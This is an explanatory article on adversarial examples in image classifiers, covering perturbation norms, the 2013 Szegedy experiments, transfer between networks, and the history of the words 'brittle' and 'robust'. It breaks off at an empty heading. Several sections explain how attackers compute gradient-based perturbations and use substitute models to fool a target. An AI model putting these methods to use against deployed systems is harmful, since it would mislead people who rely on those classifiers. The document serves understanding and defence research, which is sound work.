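# Brittleness and robustness: how neural network failure under small input changes is named, defined and measured

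## How small changes to an image fool a neural network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model produce a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs altered to fool an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "panda" or "ostrich" to a picture. The classifier may label a photograph correctly but give a different label to an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by running the program on labelled examples. Researchers call a network brittle if it works on ordinary inputs but fails abruptly after a small change, and robust if its behaviour stays within a stated tolerance under a stated set of changes.

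Deep learning researchers took up the problem after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which went online in December 2013. It remains unsolved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". One ordinary network in their experiments labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to such small changes a "toy" problem in *Position*, yet still describe it as largely unsolved.

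### Images, classifiers and loss

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, which researchers usually rescale so that 0 is black and 1 is white. Reading the grid row by row gives a list of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection for testing classifiers, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. Colour images need three values per pixel, so a 32-by-32 photograph in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, has 3,072 numbers, and a 224-by-224 photograph has 150,528. A list of 784 numbers is also a point in a space with 784 dimensions, so researchers can describe one image as near another.

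A classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns one label from a fixed set. The network computes a probability for every label, and f returns the label with the highest probability. The loss measures how bad the network's output is for a given image and label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Developers train the network by reducing the average loss over a large set of labelled images. To do this, they use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

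An attack uses the same machinery on the other variable. Training searches over the weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, explain, keeps the weights fixed and searches over the image for a perturbation δ that makes the loss large:

maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. Suppose an image has four pixels and the input gradient is (3, −1, 0, 2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Brightening the second pixel by the same amount lowers the loss by about 0.01, so the attacker would darken it. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient with roughly as much computation as one training step on one image.

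### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a number, and a norm supplies it. Take the four-pixel image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40) and a changed copy, (0.23, 0.46, 0.90, 0.40). The perturbation is δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). Its L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares:

‖δ‖₂ = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05

Its L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is 0.04, the largest change to any single pixel, ignoring the sign. If an attacker moves all four pixels by 0.04, the L∞ norm is still 0.04, but the L2 norm rises to 0.08.

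The ε-ball around x is the set of all images within distance ε of x. Under the L∞ norm with ε = 0.04, the ball contains both changed copies, because no pixel has changed by more than 0.04. Under the L2 norm with ε = 0.05, it contains the copy with two altered pixels but not the one with four. An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, while an L2 limit applies to the total change, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them.

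The gap between the two norms grows with the size of the image. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74. A value of ε is therefore meaningless without its norm. The 2013 experiments used another scale, the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which the paper calls distortion. For the four-pixel example with two altered pixels, it is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025.

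### The 2013 experiment

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the effect in 2011 but left it "in my drawer" for well over a year, he recalled in an interview (Scale AI, *Christian Szegedy*). Later work usually treats his 2013 paper as the origin. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, credits it with the first empirical observation, which slightly overstates its priority. Goodfellow, a co-author, describes the discovery in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) as concurrent with work by Battista Biggio and colleagues, who published gradient-based attacks on neural networks earlier in 2013. But Szegedy's paper caught the attention of the deep learning community. ICLR, the conference where it appeared, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences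 (ICLR, 2024).

Szegedy and colleagues posed the question as a search for the nearest mistake. Pick an image x and a wrong label l. Then:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

In the paper, r stands for the perturbation. Pixel values are limited to a range because a list with numbers outside it is not an image.

This problem is hard to solve exactly. A label jumps from one value to another, so f has no useful gradient to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for the wrong label, which does change smoothly:

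minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with the same limit on pixel values

The attacker here lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, whereas the attacker in the lecture notes raises the loss for the right one. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises a large perturbation. If c is too high, the search returns a perturbation too small to change the label. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The method therefore repeats the search for a range of values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which restates the problem with the squared L2 distance, describes this as a line search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. For each c, an optimiser called L-BFGS carries out the search by following the gradient and using the gradients from earlier steps to estimate how the loss curves. Attackers have since found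 much faster methods.

The procedure would find the smallest perturbation that fools the network if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search can settle on a larger perturbation. The distances in the paper are therefore upper bounds, and the nearest mistake may be closer.

They tried the method on three kinds of system: small classifiers for MNIST digits; AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet photograph-recognition contest; and a large network for images from YouTube, on top of which they trained a car detector. They found a close adversarial example for every network and every image they tried.

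On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test digits. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy to 0%. The distortion needed to do this was 0.065 for a network with two layers of 200 units and 0.14 for a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights, but the linear classifier also misclassified 20% of ordinary digits. A classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that first learns to compress and rebuild its input, required a distortion of 0.086 and had an error rate of 1.9% on ordinary digits, so greater resistance did not always mean much lower accuracy.

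Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes, so the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is as large as the whole range from black to white and about sixteen times the adversarial distortion. It made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%. At a standard deviation of 0.1, noise caused no errors in either of the two-layer networks.

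For an image of 784 pixels, 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6. Goodfellow looked for the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, and found a 4 and a 9 at an L2 distance of 2.83. Most pairs are further apart, but the comparison suggests that the MNIST perturbations were modest rather than tiny.

Photographs needed smaller changes than handwritten digits. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper prints a row of such altered photographs, chosen at random, all of which AlexNet labelled as ostriches. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the experiment and found somewhat larger values but the same pattern, with a mean distortion of 0.089 over 900 MNIST examples and 0.0107 over 112 ImageNet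 examples on a different network, VGG16.

### Examples that fool a second network

To check whether these mistakes were accidents of a particular training run, Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial examples made for one network to other networks. Examples made for the network with 200-unit layers caused an error rate of 20.3% in the network with 100-unit layers, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6%. Some of the other figures overstate how well the examples transferred. The heavily penalised linear classifier got 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong, so the alterations had not increased its error rate.

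In a second test, the researchers removed the shared training data by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Then they made adversarial versions of the test digits for one of the first two networks. They also enlarged each change to a distortion of 0.1, keeping its direction the same. The table gives the share of digits that each network got wrong.

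| Change to the test digits | Distortion | Network under attack | Different layer sizes, same half | Same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, stretched | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the original size, the effect on the network with separate training data is weak, with 5.9% errors against 2.4% for noise. The stretched examples are much better evidence, because a network that shared no training images with the target got 43% of them wrong, against 2.7% for noise of the same size. Researchers call this transfer, and Goodfellow credits the 2013 paper with the first observation of it. Because of transfer, an attacker who cannot see a model's weights can train a substitute, attack that, and try the results on the real target.

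The paper also describes two early attempts at a remedy. In one, the researchers mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on large weights. The test used ordinary digits, so it did not measure whether the new network was any harder to attack.

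The other attempt was to calculate, for each layer of AlexNet, the largest factor by which the layer could magnify a change in its input. The eight factors range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have guaranteed that small perturbations could not change the output much, but a product this large doesn't show whether they can. As the paper acknowledges, a real perturbation may never reach the limit at every layer.

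### Why the result was a surprise

According to Goodfellow, few researchers would have found adversarial examples interesting before about 2013, because machine learning systems made so many mistakes anyway. Networks then began to match human scores on several benchmarks, even though the test images were not in the training data and differed greatly from the training images pixel by pixel. It seems natural to assume that a network that can correctly classify a new photograph of a dog can also classify a near-copy of a photograph it already gets right. The results with random noise fit that assumption.

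Slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, discuss the problem under the heading "How Can This Be?". They note that the networks were not overfitting in any obvious sense, since they did well on new images. One explanation in the slides is that training rewards correct answers on images like those in the training set but does not reward stability in the gaps around them. Mądry and colleagues make the same argument more formally. Standard training minimises the average loss over images drawn from some distribution. An attacker does not draw at random, so a low average loss does not guarantee a low loss on the perturbations an attacker would choose.

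Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to nearly every image, much as there are fractions arbitrarily close to any point on the number line. This cannot be literally true, because the probabilities that a network computes vary continuously with the input. Unless two labels tie for the highest probability, every image has some radius within which its label stays the same. The 2013 experiments measured an upper limit on that radius, and for photographs a change of that size was often too small for a person to see.

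## How the words brittle and robust came to be used of neural networks

Both words were in use before Szegedy and colleagues published their results. Computer scientists had called programs brittle since at least the early 1980s, and statisticians had called some of their methods robust since the 1950s. The two groups had different kinds of change in mind, and people writing about neural networks still use both ideas.

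### Brittle expert systems

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist, usually by applying a long list of if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, found such programs often very impressive within their own domains, but wrote that their lack of common sense made them "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had originally planned for, and that they usually did not recognise their own limitations. He put "brittle" in quotation marks, so he may have expected some readers to find the word unfamiliar.

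His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN asked about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, then applied the if-then rules that matched the answers. On the cases it was built for, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. It could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up.

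When a user named a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, the program returned "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but the physician could at least see that something had gone wrong. The cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked like any other recommendation.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's definition, which they dated to 1983, and extended the complaint to large software in general. They argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge. A doctor whose training does not cover a case still knows, for example, that an object cannot be in two places at once. For their project, Cyc, they planned to spend a decade entering such knowledge into a computer by hand.

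Cyc was also meant to reason by analogy. Suppose it had stored a comparison between medicine and warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it then found a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy, and no medical counterpart, it could propose a medical version. Lenat and his co-authors considered machine learning as an alternative but thought it had trouble scaling up, because a program that starts with little knowledge can't easily acquire more.

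John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, took the opposite view in a 1986 chapter called *Escaping Brittleness*. His systems also used if-then rules, but no expert had to write them all. The rules competed to control what the system did, and a rule gained strength when it contributed to a success. A genetic algorithm then recombined parts of the strong rules to produce new ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow writes in *Much coming from little* that builders of expert systems put questions to an expert, while Holland exposed the system to experience and let it learn.

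Learning was still considered a remedy for brittleness. *AI and Brittlenss*, lecture notes from Middlesex University, defines brittleness as breakdown outside a restricted domain and calls learning "certainly part of the solution". It adds that machine learning at the time generally worked only on simplified or preprocessed data.

### Brittle software and small changes

MYCIN failed on the patient with cholera because the case was of a new kind, not a slightly altered version of a meningitis case. McCarthy's definition of brittleness does not mention the size of the change, but programmers who applied the word to ordinary software did mention it. *On Brittleness* (Mantei, 2000), a page from a programmers' wiki, draws an analogy with materials that break under stress when others would bend. It calls a system brittle if a small change in its inputs or operating conditions makes it fail completely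 instead of getting gradually worse. The year-2000 problem is an example. A program that stored only the last two digits of the year could handle 31 December 1999 correctly and fail on the next day's date.

Some AI researchers used the word in this way before the 2013 paper. In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, a 2011 article, Cox and Perlis wrote that autonomous systems tend to break when they meet "even slight deviations from the situations anticipated by their designers". They proposed adding a software layer to reason about the system's own failures. But Cox and Perlis were describing deviations from what designers had anticipated, and a situation can differ slightly from a plan and yet be new to the system. The experiments on neural networks, by contrast, started from an input that the network had already classified correctly.

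### Robust statistics and robust optimisation

The statistician George Box brought the word robust into statistics in 1953. Many standard tests assume that the data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Box pointed out that tests for comparing the averages of several groups still gave nearly correct results when this assumption was false, and he called this property robustness. A common test for comparing how widely the groups were spread was not robust. Statisticians often ran it first to check whether it was safe to compare the averages, which Box likened to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether conditions are calm enough for an ocean liner.

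In a simpler case, the median of a set of measurements is robust to one wild error, but the mean is not. Five measurements of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 have a mean and a median of 10.0. If someone types the last one as 102, the mean rises to 28.4 but the median is still 10.0.

In 1964 Peter Huber gave statisticians a way to design estimates for robustness. He assumed that most of the data come from a normal distribution and a small share, ε, from an unknown one. (This ε is a fraction of the data, not a distance.) He then looked for the estimate with the smallest variance under the worst contamination he allowed. His solution treats points near the centre much as a mean does, but limits the influence of distant ones.

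Box asked whether a method still worked under the departures from its assumptions that researchers often meet in practice. Huber's question was harsher, because he asked how badly a method could fail and tried to limit the damage. In the 2013 experiments, neural networks passed a test like Box's, with moderate random noise, but failed a worst-case test like Huber's.

Robust optimisation applies the worst-case idea to decisions. The decision-maker does not know the exact data but can list what they might be, and solves

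minimise over decisions w: the maximum of cost(w, u) over all allowed data u

Suppose a courier can choose between two roads. The first takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when there are roadworks, while the second always takes between 35 and 40. The second road is the robust choice because its worst time is 40 minutes, compared with 60 for the first. On a clear day, it takes the courier at least 15 minutes longer than the first road would.

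*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable limits on their sensitivity, traces adversarial training directly to this kind of problem. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. The resemblance is close, with the network's weights corresponding to the decision w and the perturbation to the uncertain data u. But the courier can easily compare two roads, while finding the exact worst perturbation for a large network is usually infeasible.

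### Learning against an opponent before 2013

Spam filtering gave researchers a practical reason to think about the worst case. Once a filter is in use, spammers rewrite their messages to get past it, so the messages it has to classify no longer resemble the ones it learned from. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game in which each alteration carries a penalty for the spammer. They worked out which alterations would still benefit the spammer, and then which filter would do best against them.

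Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis used the word robust for a similar problem in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006). They assumed an opponent who could delete a limited number of features from each input, such as words in an email or pixels in a handwritten digit, and trained classifiers to do as well as possible after the most harmful deletion. A classifier that relies on a single word does badly when that word is deleted, so the training favours classifiers that rely on several features. Seven years before the paper on deep networks, this was already a worst-case definition of robustness that specified the allowed changes.

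Biggio and colleagues also came from computer security, and their 2013 attacks worked on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, as well as on neural networks. In a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote, Brau and colleagues say the systematic study of worst-case perturbations began with this security question. That is partly a participant's account, but the earlier papers on spam support it.

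The security researchers' vocabulary of attacks and defences became standard. It can mislead by suggesting intent, since a perturbation may do the same harm by accident. Brau and colleagues keep the word "attack" because it is short, and note that none of their mathematics assumes intent.

### The wording of the first papers on deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues used robust mainly in this inherited sense. They wrote that one would expect a good object-recognition network "to be robust to small perturbations of its input". In their layer-by-layer analysis of AlexNet, they wrote of stability and "unstability". They called the places where networks go wrong "blind spots", but did not call the networks brittle.

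They also used robust of the adversarial examples themselves, which they found to be "relatively robust". By this they meant that the examples often transferred to other networks. The same word therefore described a quality that the networks lacked and one that the attacks on them had. There is no contradiction, because a claim of robustness depends on what has to stay the same and under which changes:

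| Source | What is robust | What has to stay the same | Under which changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 1953 | Tests that compare averages | How often the test gives a false alarm | Data that do not follow a normal distribution |
| Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | A spam filter or digit classifier | Its accuracy | Deletion of a limited number of features |
| Szegedy and colleagues | A neural network | The label it gives an image | Small perturbations of the image |
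| Szegedy and colleagues | An adversarial example | Its ability to cause a mistake | A switch to a different network |

The second usage has also lasted. In the 2018 paper *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Anish Athalye and colleagues use "robust" to describe altered images and objects that keep fooling a classifier when the viewpoint changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, preferred the language of security. They wrote that networks are "vulnerable" to adversarial examples and looked for models that "resist" them. But they credited an adversarially trained network with "greater robustness" than an ordinary one. It misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made for it. They also described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case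 error when an adversary perturbs the data, which is the robust optimisation problem stated in words.

For several years researchers mixed these vocabularies. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio put "robust to adversarial examples" in the title of a paper in December 2014. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) describes networks as "vulnerable" to adversarial perturbations and some nonlinear ones as "more robust" in the same sentence. The influential 2017 paper on adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues has "resistant to adversarial attacks" in its title. Some mathematicians kept the older terms: the subtitle of *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) is "Why deep learning is unstable despite the existence of stable neural networks".

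### Learned systems become brittle

It is not clear who first called neural networks brittle because of adversarial examples. By 2019 the usage needed no explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) begins its introduction with "the pervasive brittleness of deep neural networks". It then calls adversarial examples a particularly worrying case of this brittleness, so brittleness was the broader term. The works it cites for brittleness include a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that tests classifiers on images with ordinary damage such as noise, blur and fog.

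Ilyas and colleagues also applied the word to features, meaning patterns in the data, and called some of them "highly predictive, yet brittle". Such a pattern helps to identify the correct label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it so that it points to a wrong one. On this account, a brittle network has learned real information that an attacker can easily change, whereas a brittle expert system lacked the knowledge it needed for a new case.

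The word was now used of systems built by the method Holland had recommended for escaping brittleness. Mitchell (2021) writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that expert systems turned out to be brittle because the experts relied on subconscious knowledge that was missing from the rules. Deep learning, she adds, does not need hand-written rules but has its own problem, shortcut learning, in which a network can pick up associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, it might recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow at the beach.

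Learning delivered much of what its supporters had hoped for. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* recounts how attempts to give computers enough background knowledge to understand speech failed, while statistical models trained on large collections of text succeeded. By 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines were using neural networks from Bell Labs to recognise digits. Cyc did not provide a better answer to brittleness. Brachman and Levesque (2021) write in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that no robust system with common sense ever came out of that line of work.

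The failures of image classifiers do not refute Holland either. His systems were supposed to keep learning while they were in use, but an image classifier's weights usually stay fixed once its developers finish training it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes brittleness to this arrangement. When conditions change, a person has to notice the errors, work out the cause and retrain the system, because it cannot adapt by itself. This plausibly explains failures that develop as the world changes. It explains adversarial examples less well, since an attacker can produce one as soon as training ends, before the world has changed.

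Like MYCIN, neural networks often fail to recognise their limitations, which is part of McCarthy's definition of brittleness. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network trained on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. It assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers, so the output alone would have given a user no reason to doubt them.

### Failure beside a correct answer

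Brittleness used to mean failure outside a system's field of competence. It now also means failure on an input only slightly different from one the system gets right, and many writers use the word for both without distinguishing them.

Brachman and Levesque define brittleness as failure "just beyond the boundaries of the expertise" and cite the 2013 paper as evidence that trained systems have the same weakness as expert systems. The comparison is loose, because the altered photographs showed the same objects as the originals, which the network had labelled correctly. Szegedy and colleagues also used images from a digit classifier's training set when they measured how much distortion would reduce its accuracy to 0%. If a network has an area of expertise, that area should include near-copies of its own training images.

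In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) gives both meanings within a few paragraphs. She first says that brittleness occurs when an algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, as when a speech system trained on one accent fails on another. Later she says it occurs when a vision system can no longer recognise an object because of "some small perturbation". Her examples include snow over lane markings, a branch in front of a traffic sign, four stickers that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a change to a single pixel. A driver can see the snow or the branch and slow down, but would have no warning of the changed pixel.

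The right repair may also depend on which meaning is intended. Engineers who find that a car misreads signs behind branches often collect more pictures of such signs, but Cummings doubts they can ever collect enough for every new condition. For adversarial examples, it is not obvious which pictures are missing, since the network already has the original image and its correct label.

Mitchell separates the meanings more, using brittleness for errors in situations that differ from the training data and calling networks "vulnerable" to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) instead treats adversarial examples as the evidence that networks' intelligence is "brittle".

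There is a way to bring the two meanings back together. A training distribution describes which inputs are likely to occur, and an image can be very close to an ordinary photograph in pixel values while being very unlikely to occur. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets". Goodfellow and colleagues compared a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of sham house fronts, which works well on natural data but which unlikely inputs expose as a fake. In the same spirit, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* defines brittleness as worse performance on inputs that depart from the training distribution and lists four kinds of departure:

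- Covariate shift: the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs receives night-time ones.
- Label shift: some answers become more or less common, as when more patients have flu in winter but the symptoms are the same.
- Concept drift: the correct answer for a given input changes over time.
- Adversarial shift: someone chooses the inputs in order to cause errors.

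Under this definition, adversarial examples are another case of a system receiving inputs unlike its training data. But an image being unlikely does not fully explain why a network mislabels it. Cameras are also unlikely to produce a photograph with mild random noise added to every pixel, yet networks usually label such images correctly. A definition based only on the training distribution is therefore not enough to identify which unlikely images will cause a mistake.

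Robust now has a more exact meaning than brittle. Brau and colleagues use brittle informally, to say that adversarial examples reveal a defect in networks, but they formally define a network as robust around an input if it gives the same label to every input within a stated distance. Nobody could have stated such a distance for MYCIN, because there was no agreed way to measure how different two patients were.

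## What counts as a small change and what counts as a failure

A stated distance is only part of what a claim of robustness has to specify. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relationship with four parts. The target is the thing that has to stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if

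distance(target before the change, target after it) ≤ tolerance, for every change in the domain

An image classifier fits this scheme in more than one way. The table fills in the four parts for two different claims.

| Part | A claim about one photograph | A claim about a set of test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The label that the network gives it | The share of photographs that the network labels correctly |
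| Modifier | The pixel values | The pixel values |
| Domain | All images within an L∞ distance of 8/255 | Rotations of up to 30 degrees |
| Tolerance | None, so the label must not change | A fall of at most five percentage points |

A network can satisfy either claim without satisfying the other, so "the model is robust" is incomplete until someone specifies the four parts. A slight change to one of them can reverse the verdict. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 56% of test photographs correctly when an attacker can shift each colour value by one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and about 21% when the attacker can shift it by two. If robustness requires at least 50% accuracy, this network is robust to one-step changes but not to two-step changes.

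The right tolerance depends on what the system is used for. Freiesleben and Grote would allow more error in a program that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers than in one that helps doctors make clinical decisions. The domain is often harder to specify. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) adopts the same definition but notes that engineers often can't anticipate how inputs will change once a system is in use. Engineers test on artificial distortions and hope these resemble the real changes closely enough.

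### Three definitions of failure

A test also needs something to compare the network's answer with. Suppose an attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x'. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the research literature. If f(x) is the label that the network gives and c(x) is the true label, the network fails by

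- prediction change, if f(x') differs from f(x), its own earlier answer;
- corrupted instance, if f(x') differs from c(x), the true label of the original;
- error region, if f(x') differs from c(x'), the true label of the altered input.

A small example shows how the three definitions differ. Suppose each input is a single number whose true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below 0, and a perfect classifier follows exactly this rule. Take x = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, so that the attacker can reach any number from −0.2 to 0.6, and suppose the attacker picks −0.1. The classifier outputs "negative", which is correct for −0.1. It still fails under the prediction-change definition, because its output for 0.2 was "positive", and under the corrupted-instance definition, because the true label of 0.2 is "positive". It can't fail under the error-region definition, because its output is always correct.

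A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is useless, but it passes the prediction-change test for every input and every ε because its answer never changes. At x = 0.2, it also passes the corrupted-instance test. It fails only the error-region test, which counts its answer for −0.1 as a mistake.

The definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and no allowed change alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". With ε = 0.1, the attacker can reach only numbers from 0.1 to 0.3, which are all positive, so the perfect classifier passes all three tests.

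When truth proximity does not hold, the definitions can give very different measurements. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" to a string of bits only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and a program has learned a rule that lists 40. In a random string, about 20 of those 40 bits are 0, so an attacker has to flip about 20 bits on average to change the program's answer. The program therefore looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to make the true answer "yes" while the program still answers "no", which by their theorem takes five flips or fewer on average.

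They recommend the error-region definition for this reason, but most experiments use corrupted instance. A test set has a label for each original image, but nobody has labelled the altered copies, and an attack may try thousands of them. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, therefore regard error region as usually impossible to measure. Prediction change needs no labels, but as they point out, a network can satisfy it by always giving the same wrong answer. Corrupted instance avoids that problem and needs only the original images' labels.

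Researchers then have to assume that the label of x is correct and also applies to x'. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the true class. Liu also warns that confusing the definitions can lead to claims that only seem to contradict each other. Whether the label still applies to x' depends on the perturbation set, meaning all the changes that the test allows.

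### Choosing a norm and a limit

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote that the perturbation set for images should capture perceptual similarity, meaning that it should contain the images that look much like the original to a person. They used the L∞ ball, which they called a "natural notion" that others had already studied, and left better measures of similarity to future research.

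Other researchers limit the L2 norm or use norms suited to sparse changes, which affect only a few pixels. The L0 norm counts the changed values, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. The four-pixel perturbation used earlier, (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), has an L0 norm of 2 and an L1 norm of 0.07. Under an L0 limit, an attacker may turn a few pixels from black to white but must leave the rest unchanged.

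The limit of 8/255 became standard for CIFAR-10 largely through repetition. Mądry and colleagues used it for their CIFAR-10 network and invited other researchers to attack the network. Researchers commonly tested new attacks on it, and they had to use the same limit to get comparable scores. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then set the limits for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. They took these limits from earlier papers instead of measuring what people can see, and say they chose them so that the true label should stay the same.

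For most photographs this seems a reasonable assumption. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which L∞ changes altered what people saw. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255, three times the usual limit, reliably fooled human labellers. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255, four times the usual limit, could make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Both changes were well above the limits, but nobody searched systematically for the smallest change that would alter what people see, so these cases don't prove that the limits are safe for every image.

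The L∞ and L2 limits each allow changes that the other forbids. With an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 127 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about two steps each. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can change all the values by eight steps each, which far exceeds the L2 limit, but can't change any value by more than eight.

Both norms can also be poor measures of how much an image has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of 19 in L2 distance. They then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original, and the change was imperceptible. A network that keeps its answer for every change of this size must label the pineapple a goldfinch. The same problem can arise in any photograph of a small object, because an attacker can cover the object by changing only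 a few pixels.

Norms can also exaggerate a change. Suppose a row of six pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), shows a white bar on a black background. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). One pixel has gone from black to white and another from white to black, so the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the picture looks nearly the same to a person.

### Rotations and shifts

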